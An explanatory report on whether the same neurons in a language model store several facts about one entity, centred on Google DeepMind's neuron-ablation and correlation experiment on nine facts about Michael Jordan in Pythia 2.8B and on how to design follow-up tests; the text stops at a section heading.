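# Do the same neurons store several facts about one entity? Testing it with neuron ablation and correlation

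## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A capable model continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" and "Michael Jordan was drafted to the NBA in" with "1984". Neither prompt contains its answer, so the model must produce both answers from its weights, the numbers set during training. Small units called neurons do much of the computation that leads from the name to the answer, and even a modest model has hundreds of thousands of them. If a researcher disables one neuron, the probability of "basketball" may drop a little. Does the probability of "1984" also drop, or does each fact about Jordan depend on separate neurons?

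The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. In December 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested it on Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in a series of posts on how models recall facts. The team was weighing two hypotheses about how the model gets from a name to the facts, only one of which requires shared neurons. A measurement on nine facts about Jordan found very low correlations for nearly every pair, which was evidence against sharing. Understanding the test requires knowing where a neuron sits in the network and what it adds.

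### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

Text enters a model as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied two models, each with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, while "Pietro Mennea" is four (Piet, ro, Men, nea).

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 2,560 numbers in Pythia 2.8B. It starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token itself, and each layer adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention uses separate units called attention heads to bring in information from other positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. If x is the stream before the layer, and a and m are the vectors that attention and the MLP produce,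 the stream after the layer is x + a + m.

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares a direction in the stream to a slider. There may be a slider for "plays basketball", for example, and a layer pushes it up by adding a vector along that direction. Researchers call a property represented this way a feature.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, and Pythia 2.8B has roughly 10,000 of them in each layer. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe it as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that supplies the output. Call the input weights of neuron j uⱼ and its output vector vⱼ. Leaving aside normalisation and bias terms, its activation is a single number,

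hⱼ = σ(uⱼ · x),

where σ is a function that lets large positive values through and squashes negative ones to about zero. The neuron then adds hⱼvⱼ to the stream, and the whole MLP output is the sum of these products over all neurons in the layer. So a neuron has one number that varies with the input and one vector that never varies. It can add more or less of that vector, but it cannot add basketball on one occasion and 1984 on another.

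After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Studies of recall usually use the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, called its log probability. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both halve the probability, so both lower the log probability by 0.69. Differences in log probability therefore allow proportional changes to be compared between a fact the model recalls with confidence and one it barely recalls.

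In this report, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, as in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025). The object is the answer the model has to supply. For example, "Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball" and "Michael Jordan, was drafted to the NBA in, 1984" have the same subject but different relations and objects.

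### How the answer gets from the name to the end of the prompt

Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify the player, because many people share each name. The model's early attention layers therefore combine the parts of the name on its final token, " Jordan". In Pythia 2.8B, layers 0 and 1 do nearly all of this. When Google DeepMind replaced the attention output of every layer from 2 onwards with its average, the model's accuracy on athletes' sports fell only slightly. The combined representation on " Jordan" is close to a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. First-name and surname vectors occupy different parts of the space, so the model represents "Duncan" differently as a first name than as a surname.

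Early MLP layers then add what the model has stored about the person. Geva and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 and GPT-J by projecting the stream at the last token of the name onto the vocabulary. They measured what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens related to the subject, judged against Wikipedia paragraphs. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". Zeroing out ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The narrower study of Pythia 2.8B places the lookup of an athlete's sport mainly in MLP layers 2 to 6. By layer 6, a simple linear readout recovers the sport with about 90% accuracy.

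Attention in these models looks only backwards, so nothing at the " Jordan" position can depend on later words. Two prompts that are identical up to and including the name produce exactly the same activations there, whether the next words are "plays the sport of" or "was drafted to the NBA in". The same neurons therefore fire for both facts, but whether they matter for both is an open question. It depends on whether the vector each neuron adds helps one answer or several. Google DeepMind's team also found that the sport can be read at the final token of the name, with little loss of accuracy, when the prompt contains only the name. The model evidently looks up attributes before the text indicates which one is needed.

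The model must then move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt, which it does mostly through later attention heads. According to Geva and colleagues, information about the relation reaches the final position first, followed by information from the subject. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, compared with 35% to 45% for blocking attention to the other words. In 68% of GPT-2's correct answers, at least one attention layer's output to the final position had the answer as its top token, versus 31% for the MLP layers. In Pythia 2.8B, a single head, number 20 in layer 16, moves much of the information about an athlete's sport. When Google DeepMind replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the last name token with a fixed linear readout built from that head's weights, accuracy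 fell from 100% to 98%.

Some of an answer's probability comes from the words of the relation rather than the subject's name. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies "relation heads", which attend to those words and raise the probability of a whole class of fitting answers, almost regardless of the subject. For example, the phrase "plays the sport of" makes basketball more likely whoever the sentence is about, and the neurons at " Jordan" don't contribute to that increase.

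The pathway is also better established for some models than for others. Choe and colleagues compared 17 models and found the early MLP pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Their evidence for attention is not entirely consistent. Restoring components and knocking them out both supported it, but severing those attention layers caused hardly any drop, which they attributed to a weakness of the severing method. A study of MLP neurons in a Qwen model may therefore cover a smaller part of the recall mechanism than the same study in Pythia would.

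### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The early MLP layers receive roughly "Michael" plus "Jordan" and have to produce "plays basketball". Neither half of the name implies this on its own, so the lookup needs a logical AND, which addition alone cannot compute.

A single neuron can store several facts about one entity. Suppose its input weights give 1 for "Michael" as the first name and 1 for "Jordan" as the last name, and a bias subtracts 1. The full name gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron fires. Michael Smith and Keith Jordan both give 0, and any other name gives −1, which σ turns into 0. If the neuron's output vector contains basketball, Chicago and 1984, firing adds all three facts to the output in one step. Beckmann's idealised diagram of recall also shows one Michael Jordan unit connected to several facts.

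Large models probably don't use one neuron per person, though, because that would be wasteful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The paper describes a tiny network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, since features whose directions are not at right angles affect each other, but there is little interference when few features are active at once. A space with many dimensions also has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles. Facts about people seem well suited to superposition, because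 a given token position normally belongs to the name of one person.

*Single-step detokenization* is Google DeepMind's version of the AND-neuron account, with superposition added. Detokenization is the conversion of raw tokens into the thing they jointly name. Each neuron fires for many athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. One neuron might respond to (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan), which covers Michael Jordan and his fellow player Tim Duncan. It will also misfire on Tim Jordan, and whenever it fires it adds Duncan's facts along with Jordan's. The other neurons that fire for Jordan also add his facts, but each covers a different set of athletes, so the correct facts add up while the errors tend to cancel.

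*Hash and lookup* splits the work in two. To see why a model might bother, imagine a neuron that ought to fire for every basketball player and that works directly on the summed name tokens. Write s for its total input before σ. Then

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan),

because the same four contributions appear on each side. If both real players exceed the firing threshold, at least one of the two invented ones must exceed it as well. The hypothesis is that early layers get around this by turning each name into a hash, a distinctive code that is nearly at right angles to the code of every other name, even a name that shares a token with it. Later neurons map these codes to attributes. One could fire on the codes of all basketball players and add "plays basketball"; another could fire on the codes of everyone who played for a Chicago team and add that.

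The two stories have different implications for shared neurons. To a first approximation, a neuron's contribution at " Jordan" to a given fact is its activation multiplied by the component of its output vector along that fact's readout direction. The readout direction is the direction in which a change to the residual stream most alters the log probability of the answer. The activation is the same for all of Jordan's facts, so any difference in the neuron's contribution between facts has to come from how its output vector aligns with each readout direction.

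Under single-step detokenization, the neuron has computed "this is Michael Jordan" and its output vector contains all his facts, so the model has no need to compute this separately for the sport and for the draft year. A neuron that fires strongly for Jordan should then matter a good deal for each fact, and a silent neuron should matter for none. A neuron's importance need not be identical across facts even if the hypothesis is right. For example, the neuron that covers both Jordan and Duncan may promote basketball more strongly than Chicago, because both men played basketball but Duncan never played for Chicago. But across thousands of neurons, importance for one fact should predict importance for another fairly well.

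Hash and lookup makes a looser prediction. The basketball neuron matters for Jordan's sport but not for his draft year, so the lookup neurons for different facts may overlap but don't have to. The neurons that produce the hash come before every lookup. Damaging one of them distorts the code used to look up every fact about Jordan, and could disturb several answers at once, each in a different way. Finding separate neurons for separate facts would therefore be strong evidence against single-step detokenization, while finding some sharing would be much weaker evidence against hash and lookup. Google DeepMind's team deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form so that they could be falsified, and did not expect either to be exactly true.

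### What "shared" means here

It is common to hear that facts in a language model are "spread across many neurons", and that phrase can cover three different claims.

Polysemanticity means that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. In factual recall, a polysemantic neuron is one used to recall facts about many entities.

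Distribution concerns how a model stores a single fact. The fact that Jordan played basketball, for example, may depend on small contributions from hundreds of neurons, none of them essential. Barez and colleagues trace discussion of concepts distributed over multiple units back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

Sharing, the subject of this report, means that several facts about one entity depend on the same neurons. Neither polysemanticity nor distribution is enough to establish whether sharing occurs. The imagined basketball neuron is polysemantic because it responds to hundreds of players, but it contributes only one fact about each. An entity cell is the reverse case, a neuron that is selective for one entity and gives access to many facts about it. Yona and colleagues report such neurons most clearly in the model Qwen2.5-7B. Distribution also leaves the question open. If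 Jordan's sport depends on 500 neurons and his draft year on 500, the two groups could be identical or have no neurons in common, and studying either fact alone would not reveal which.

Evidence of superposition does not distinguish single-step detokenization from hash and lookup either. Single-step detokenization relies on superposition, and so does hash and lookup if there are more names to encode than dimensions to hold the codes. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because neurons would also look polysemantic if the network's features merely failed to line up with individual neurons, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

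That last possibility limits what any answer about neurons can establish. Beckmann notes that his diagram also holds if the Michael Jordan feature is a direction across many neurons, because the weights can still connect that direction to several facts. The combined output of those neurons would contain the sport, the team and the draft year, but each neuron's own output vector might point towards one fact and away from another. A researcher who disabled the neurons one by one could find little overlap between the neurons that affect each fact, even though all the facts depended on the same direction.

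## The original experiment: nine facts about Michael Jordan

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts that a Google DeepMind team published on 23 December 2023, began this line of work. The team wanted to explain, neuron by neuron, how MLP layers 2 to 6 of Pythia 2.8B turn an athlete's name into a sport, which was a broader aim than testing for shared neurons. After six to seven person-months, they judged that they had mostly failed. The Jordan experiment was one of their several attempts to falsify single-step detokenization.

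Neel Nanda, who led the project, later called the results "fairly negative" and wrote that he had seen little work build on them. Researchers still study single neurons, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts.

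### How the team ran it

The team already had 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia assigned more than 50% probability to the correct sport. They struggled to find other facts that the model could complete about so many people, so they picked one athlete, Michael Jordan, and found nine such facts about him.

| Fact about Jordan | Token scored | Rest of the answer, not scored |
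|---|---|---|
| Sport | basketball | none |
| State where he attended college | North | Carolina |
| Year of his NBA draft | 1984 | none |
| Team he played for | Chicago | Bulls |
| Team he had a majority stake in | Charlotte | Hornets |
| Film he starred in | Space | Jam |
| League | NBA | none |
| Year he played at the Olympics | 1992 | none |
| Shirt number | 23 | none |

The team scored only the first token of each answer, so some of the nine measurements test only part of a fact. For the college question, for instance, they measured the probability of "North", which could also begin "North Dakota". Google DeepMind's list gives the relations and answers but not the complete prompts. In the main work on sports, each question followed a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", because Google DeepMind had found that this made the model much better at the task.

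For each neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6, the team then replaced its activation on the " Jordan" token with its average activation on the final name tokens of the 1,500 athletes, a method called mean ablation. They ran the rest of the model as usual and measured the neuron's effect on each fact as the change in the log probability of the correct answer. For example, if ablating one neuron lowers the probability of "basketball" from 0.90 to 0.88 and the probability of "1984" from 0.30 to 0.29, its effects on the two facts are about −0.02 and −0.03.

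The choice of average affects what the test can detect. If a neuron responds the same way to every athlete's name, ablation barely changes its activation, so its measured effect is close to zero even if it contributes a lot to the answer. The experiment therefore measures what neurons contribute because the name is Jordan's rather than another athlete's.

Across the five layers, the full experiment gives about 50,000 effects for each fact, or about 450,000 in all. The effects for one fact form its effect profile. For each of the 36 pairs of facts, the team calculated the correlation between the two profiles across neurons. The correlation for basketball and 1984, for example, is high if the neurons whose loss hurts "basketball" most also tend to be the ones whose loss hurts "1984" most.

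The detailed account describes mean ablation, but the overview by Nanda and colleagues describes resample ablation, in which the team substituted activations from 64 athletes, drawn at random from those who did not play basketball, one at a time. A neuron that responds to basketball players in general would tend to show a larger effect under resampling, because the average over all 1,500 athletes includes other basketball players, whereas the 64 replacements exclude them. The posts don't explain the discrepancy, but both report little correlation between facts.

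### Low correlations, with one exception

Google DeepMind described the correlations as "very low", but the text gives no coefficients, so it is unclear whether that means 0.02 or 0.2, which would be interpreted rather differently. The team called the correlation moderate for only one pair of facts, the year of Jordan's NBA draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992).

Nanda suspected that this pair stood out because both answers are years, though he said he would not have predicted it and had no good explanation for it. Some neurons may make years in general more likely, or years in the late twentieth century. Ablating such a neuron would make both answers less likely. The two facts would then share neurons because both answers are years, whereas single-step detokenization requires them to share neurons because both are about Jordan.

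None of the pairs among basketball, NBA and Chicago reached a moderate correlation, even though basketball and the NBA are very closely related and the Chicago Bulls are an NBA team. Even under hash and lookup, one might expect a neuron that fires for basketball players to raise the probability of both "basketball" and "NBA".

Pythia may look up the sport and the league through different neurons, which would make the separation between facts even sharper than hash and lookup requires. Or the measurement may be poor at detecting shared neurons. The pair of years shows that it can detect some relationships, but not how strong a relationship must be to be detected. The team reported no comparison that would settle this, such as the correlation between two wordings of the same fact.

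The 36 correlations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same nine profiles and each profile enters eight of them. If the measurements for one fact were mostly noise, that alone would give eight low correlations. Still, for the strong form of single-step detokenization to be true, almost every profile would have to be badly distorted, and the team had a second reason to doubt that.

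### What the result rules out

That second reason came from scatter plots of the effects, which also showed no apparent relation. The team inspected them because a correlation coefficient reduces tens of thousands of points to one number, which Google DeepMind acknowledged might hide some structure. For instance, a small group of neurons that mattered for both facts could go unnoticed among thousands that mattered for neither. The plots make a large hidden overlap less likely, although judging 50,000 points by eye is imprecise. The coefficients also appear to be signed correlations, which can be low even when two facts depend on the same neurons, if those neurons help one fact and harm the other.

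The team also worried about self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a disabled part. Ablating a neuron might then have almost no effect even if the neuron matters a great deal to a fact. The team argued that under simple single-step detokenization each neuron works independently, so it should be possible to ablate neurons one at a time and interpret the results separately. This is a fair reply for layers 2 to 6. But the log probability comes from the end of the whole model, and later layers, which the hypothesis doesn't cover, could compensate too, perhaps more for one fact than for another.

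The team published these measurements only for Jordan, who is exceptionally famous. The result may well hold for other people, but the experiment doesn't show how much the correlations vary from person to person.

In the detailed post, Google DeepMind therefore concluded only that the result seems to falsify the strong form of single-step detokenization, in which each neuron that recognises Jordan writes out everything the model knows about him. If such neurons exist, they write out only a subset of these facts. A neuron could still supply, for example, his team and shirt number but not his film career.

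In their overview, Nanda and colleagues go further and say the low correlations suggest "different mechanisms for each fact". The data do not quite support this, because two facts can have uncorrelated effect profiles and still depend on a common earlier stage, such as hashing. Their account pools the neurons of all five layers, so it does not show whether neurons in the earlier layers behaved differently from those in the later ones.

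### Two companion tests

Evidence besides the Jordan experiment also counted against single-step detokenization. If each neuron reads the name and writes the facts directly, none of the five MLP layers depends on the output of another, and one layer could in principle do what all five do.

Google DeepMind tested this by ablating the paths between layers. To ablate the path from layer 2 to layer 5, for example, the team gave layer 5 an average in place of layer 2's real output, while the attention heads that later read the sport still received the real output. Any damage then had to come from what layer 5 does with layer 2's output. The team did this for each pair of layers and found significant drops in performance, especially for paths that start at layer 2. Accuracy changed less than the measures that track probabilities continuously. This is expected when many parts contribute to an answer,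 because losing one part may lower the answer's probability but still leave it the most likely answer.

So the layers do build on each other, but this is only modest evidence against single-step detokenization. As the team itself pointed out, layer 2 might do nothing except double the part of the stream that represents the surname, whoever the athlete is. Layer 3 would then learn to rely on the doubling and would fail when the ablation removed it, even though layer 2 had contributed nothing of substance to the lookup. Finding no interaction between the layers would have been strong evidence for single-step detokenization.

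The other test asked whether the neurons that supply the sport perform the logical AND on the two names themselves. For this the team used a quantity called the non-linear excess. Let E stand for a neuron's average activation over a set of names. Then

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither name).

The last term accounts for a neuron's baseline activation, which is usually well away from zero. Subtracting that baseline from each of the first three terms adds it back once overall. A neuron that fires only for the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that adds up the evidence from the two names scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and one that fires for either name scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. To calculate the averages, the team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames to get roughly 10,000 names that contain neither "Michael" nor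 "Jordan".

A neuron could have a positive excess just because an earlier layer had already computed the AND and the neuron passed it on. The team therefore counted only the increase in excess from before the activation function σ to after it. They weighted each neuron's increase by how strongly the neuron's output feeds head 20 in layer 16, which carries much of the information about sport. They then summed the results and divided by the total excess that reaches the sport readout through that head. Under single-step detokenization, the ratio should be close to 100%, because the neurons that write the sport would compute all of the AND themselves, but the median was about 23%.

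Google DeepMind considered this strong evidence of an intermediate step, but was wary of relying on it. The measure is a difference of differences of differences, and the team made many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to combine them. For example, they treated a negative excess before σ as zero, which could hide neurons that compute the AND in an unusual way. Attempts to allow for that still left the ratio far below 1, and the gap is large enough that the exact figure hardly matters.

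Only the nine-fact experiment directly tests whether the same neurons store several facts about one entity. Both companion tests cover one fact per athlete, the sport, so neither measures sharing. A model could take several steps to recognize the name Michael Jordan and then use the same neurons to supply many facts about him. That would contradict single-step detokenization, but the facts would still share neurons.

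The failure of single-step detokenization did not establish hash and lookup either. Under the strong form of hash and lookup, the early layers scramble names without regard to whom they belong to, so no information about the sport should be readable until the lookup begins. But Google DeepMind found that a linear readout of the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Its accuracy started at about 50% on the summed name tokens, compared with 33% for guessing among three sports. It rose most clearly between layers 4 and 5, partly because of a single layer-5 neuron that responds to baseball players. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for invented ones.

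Part of the hypothesis held up. The team measured how far these MLP layers went towards treating a recombined name, such as "Michael Duncan", as unrelated to the two players whose names it mixes. Most went 60% to 70% of the way, compared with 20% to 40% for layers with random weights. The team's best guess was a partial version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers hash names but also begin to look up the sport, though it found this version extremely hard to falsify.

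## Choosing the entity, the facts and the prompts

A new experiment can test entities besides Michael Jordan by using a dataset that already has several facts about each entity. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate an entity's attributes inside a model, covers five types of entity and has the same set of attributes for every entity of a given type. The version in *HyperDAS* (2025) includes about 3,500 cities, with attributes such as country, language and continent, and 928 Nobel laureates, with attributes such as field, birth year and award year.

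### Checking that the model knows each fact

The model may not have learned every fact in the dataset. Yona and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B two questions about each of 131 well-known entities. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens for only 109 of the 262 questions. Ablating neurons for the other 153 would mostly measure how a wrong answer changes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which uses facts about cities, keeps only the facts that the unmodified model predicts correctly.

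The model can answer correctly without relying much on the name, because the words "plays the sport of" make "basketball" likely for anyone. One way to check is to replace the name with unfamiliar ones and average the answer's log probability, a baseline that Yona and colleagues use for a different purpose. Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 0.90 after Jordan's name and typically 0.30 after invented names. The name then adds about 1.1 to the log probability. If the name adds almost nothing, the fact is unsuitable however confident the model is, because the neurons at " Jordan" contribute little to the answer. Names that share one part with the real one are also worth testing. For instance, the model can usually infer a Nobel laureate's gender from their first name without recognising the person.

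ParaRel is a collection of facts with several wordings for each relation. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used it to study how wording changes the neurons that matter for a fact. Some of ParaRel's answers appear in the entity's name, as in "Fiat Grande Punto is produced by", whose answer is "Fiat". A test of shared recall should exclude these items, because the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it.

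The effects of ablation are harder to measure when the model is nearly certain of the answer. The model gives every token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, raising its score by a small amount δ raises its log probability by about (1 − p)δ. That is 0.5δ when p is 0.5 but only 0.001δ when p is 0.999. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the smaller effects would not matter if the measurements were exact, but at 0.999 rounding errors may be as large as the effects. A reasonable target for the correct token is a probability between about 0.2 and 0.95.

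### First tokens

The answer's first token should also be distinctive. "Chicago" could begin "Chicago Bulls", "Chicago Bears" or "Chicago Cubs", so a neuron that promotes "Chicago" may have no connection with basketball. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, 1984 and 1992 both start with "1", so the first token doesn't distinguish them.

Google DeepMind scored only first tokens, arguing that a model can easily complete a familiar phrase once it has the first word. This is reasonable for "Carolina" after "North", but the model could need different neurons for later tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), which studied models spelling words letter by letter, offers a loose parallel. In all four models tested, the largest group of neurons was unique to the first character, while the second and third characters shared more of theirs. Spelling is a different task from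 recalling facts, so this only shows that the start of an answer can be unrepresentative.

A simple remedy is to score the whole answer by adding log probabilities:

log p(North) + log p(Carolina, given North).

If ablating a neuron moves the model from North Carolina towards North Dakota, the second term will change. The open-source code *knowledge neurons* averages its neuron scores over the answer's tokens instead. Adding and averaging the log probabilities give the same correlation, because averaging divides all of one fact's effects by the same number.

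### Keeping the text identical up to the name

All the prompts about an entity should share the same text up to and including the name, and differ only after it. In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations on the last name token will be identical across prompts.

The proof goes layer by layer. The embeddings up to " Jordan" are the same in all the prompts, and neither attention nor the MLP in the first layer can bring in anything from later positions. The second layer therefore starts from identical streams, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer.

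Ablation preserves this match. Replacing neuron j's activation hⱼ with its average h̄ⱼ changes the stream at " Jordan" by

(h̄ⱼ − hⱼ)vⱼ,

which is the same vector whether the prompt goes on to ask about the sport or the draft year. Later layers at " Jordan" also respond identically, including any compensation they make for the missing neuron. If the neuron affects "basketball" and "1984" differently, the difference must arise at the tokens after the name, where the model reads the altered stream and uses it to answer.

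Before ablating anything, a researcher can confirm the match by comparing activations across prompts. The activations should agree apart from rounding. A larger gap usually means the text before the name differs somewhere, perhaps by a single space.

Worked examples, such as Google DeepMind's one about Tiger Woods, need care for the same reason. If each relation had its own example, the text before "Michael Jordan" would differ between prompts, and so would the activations. Using the same examples in every prompt, or using none, avoids this.

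Existing prompts often need rewriting too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, uses "Paris is on the continent of", while the language prompt in *Bucketing the Good Apples* begins "People in Paris speak". The second could become "Paris is a city where people speak", so that both prompts start with the city. Both should follow a short fixed opening such as "Fact:", because a one-token name like "Paris" would otherwise be the first token of the text. Geva and colleagues suspect that GPT-like models process the first position differently from others. Blocking attention to it typically lowers the answer's probability substantially, whichever token is there.

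A fixed opening also keeps the name in the same place. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which compares neuron activations across prompts about code, uses a separate baseline for a neuron's normal activation on each of four kinds of token in each fifth of the prompt, making 20 baselines per neuron. The need for so many is a good reason to avoid comparing activations from prompts with different structures.

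### When the relation comes first

The prompt "The sport played by Michael Jordan is" puts the relation before the name. Attention at " Jordan" can therefore read "sport", so the neurons there may activate differently than they would after "The draft year of". If two facts then have dissimilar effect profiles, different neurons may have fired for each fact, or the same neurons may have fired but affected the two facts differently. Putting the name first rules out the first explanation.

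Yona and colleagues chose relation-first prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" because they were looking for neurons that stay active whatever the prompt asks about an entity. To find them, they needed to vary the request before the name. This design is good for finding entity cells, but it doesn't isolate how later parts of the model use a fixed set of activations.

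Word order also affects other parts of recall. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the relation words had a larger effect, and across more layers, when those words came before the subject. Information about the subject still reached the final position in the same range of layers.

People often ask questions with the relation first, as in "What sport did Michael Jordan play?" In a name-first prompt, the model processes the name before the relation that specifies which fact to supply, so the results may not apply to relation-first questions. Relation-first prompts are worth testing in a separate experiment that records both activations and ablation effects.

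### How much the wording of a fact matters

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on 27,610 ParaRel entries covering 36 relations. They used integrated gradients to find the "knowledge neurons" for each wording of a fact. This method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up how strongly the answer's probability responds. Neurons whose total exceeds a threshold count as knowledge neurons for that wording.

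They then calculated a consistency score for each fact:

consistency = neurons located for more than one wording ÷ neurons located for at least one wording.

Suppose three wordings give the neurons {A, B, C}, {C, D, E} and {E, F, G}. Two of the seven neurons, C and E, appear more than once, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for all three wordings would be zero.

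Chen and colleagues classed a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below 0.1. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three versions of integrated gradients they tried, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. Even the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8B averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so most of their neurons appeared for a single wording.

Part of this instability may come from the threshold. A neuron just above it for one wording and just below it for another counts as a complete mismatch, although its two scores are almost equal. But the classification also reflects a real difference in the model's behaviour. The team erased the neurons located for one wording and checked whether the model lost the fact under other wordings. In LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent facts scored 0.04 and consistent ones 0.30, where 1 means that the erasure carried over completely.

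How far this applies to neurons at the name depends on where Chen and colleagues measured. They do not state the token position, but they write that their settings follow the original methods. The first of these methods, from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), examines neurons at the masked token, where BERT predicts the missing answer. GPT-style models have no such token, and for them the *knowledge neurons* code uses the last position of the prompt by default.

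One of Chen and colleagues' examples also suggests that they measured activations at a token after the name. They compare "Christoph Ahlhaus, who has the position of" with "Christoph Ahlhaus, who holds the position of" and show different neuron activations for the two. The prompts are identical up to and including the name, so in a decoder-only model the activations on the name cannot differ. If the figure shows activations, as captioned, they come from a later token, most likely the last.

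The 77% therefore probably describes neurons near the point where the model produces the answer, which can respond directly to "has" or "holds". It is not evidence that the neurons at " Jordan" change with the wording. Their effects on the answer could change, though, because later tokens may use the same residual stream differently, so each fact should have at least two wordings. The correlation between wordings of the same fact also gives a ceiling for correlations between different facts.

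### Which facts to pair

The clearest test uses unrelated facts with different kinds of answer, such as Jordan's shirt number and his film. Little connects them except Jordan himself, so a high correlation would be hard to explain except by the shared entity or a general disturbance of the model.

Some facts imply others. For example, anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays in the NBA. If ablation has correlated effects on the two answers, the model may be deriving the league from the team, or the same neurons may support basketball in general. A low correlation is more informative, because sharing neurons between these facts would be useful even if the model had no neuron for Jordan as a whole.

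Facts with the same type of answer need separate treatment, as the two years in Jordan's list showed. Nobel laureates are useful for this because their birth year and award year are both years, but neither implies the other. Their field and birth year differ in type and are also largely independent. If only the two years correlate, the likely explanation is neurons that promote years. If both pairs correlate about equally, the answer type cannot be the main reason.

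Cities provide the pairs in which one fact implies the other. A city's country usually determines its language, and the two answers are of different types. Country and continent are a worse choice, because the country implies the continent and both answers are places, so a high correlation would have two possible explanations. The test should exclude pairs whose answers start with the same token. If someone was born and died in London, the two facts have the same answer and may behave almost like two wordings of one fact.

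### Control prompts

Four kinds of control help to show what a correlation between two facts means. The last is an addition to the usual ones.

| Control | Example | Token scored | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the same fact | Fact: Michael Jordan is a professional player of | basketball | How closely two profiles of one fact agree |
| Same relation, another entity | Fact: Tim Duncan plays the sport of | basketball | Neurons that serve the relation or the answer for many people |
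| Non-factual continuation | Fact: Michael Jordan walked into the | room | Neurons that disturb any prediction after the name |
| Answer to a different question | Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of | basketball | Neurons that promote an answer whatever the prompt asks |

For another entity, the researcher ablates the neurons at the end of that person's name, which is " Duncan" in the example. If Jordan's basketball profile resembles Duncan's basketball profile more than Jordan's draft-year profile, that would suggest that the model organises these neurons by attribute rather than by person. This is a realistic possibility, since *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that isolated relation-specific information in individual neurons, mostly in MLP layers. A baseball player is a useful second comparison because he shares Jordan's relation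 but not his answer.

The non-factual control matters because some neurons affect almost everything. The preprint *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies the original knowledge-neuron method to one layer of a language model, using 20 prompts about unrelated facts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Disabling the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas disabling neurons that stored the answer should have lowered it. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information rather than store facts. A test of 20 prompts on one layer is too small to settle that, but it shows that the same neurons can recur across facts without storing any of them. If the profile for "room" resembles those for "basketball" and "1984", a correlation between the latter two is poor evidence that the same neurons store both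 facts.

The last control is needed because *Summing Up the Facts* describes attention heads that extract the same attributes from a subject regardless of which fact the prompt is about. One of them still extracts "basketball" when the prompt is about Jordan's country. A neuron may feed such a head in every prompt, so it can have a real effect on "basketball" whether or not the prompt is about sport.

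### Using many entities

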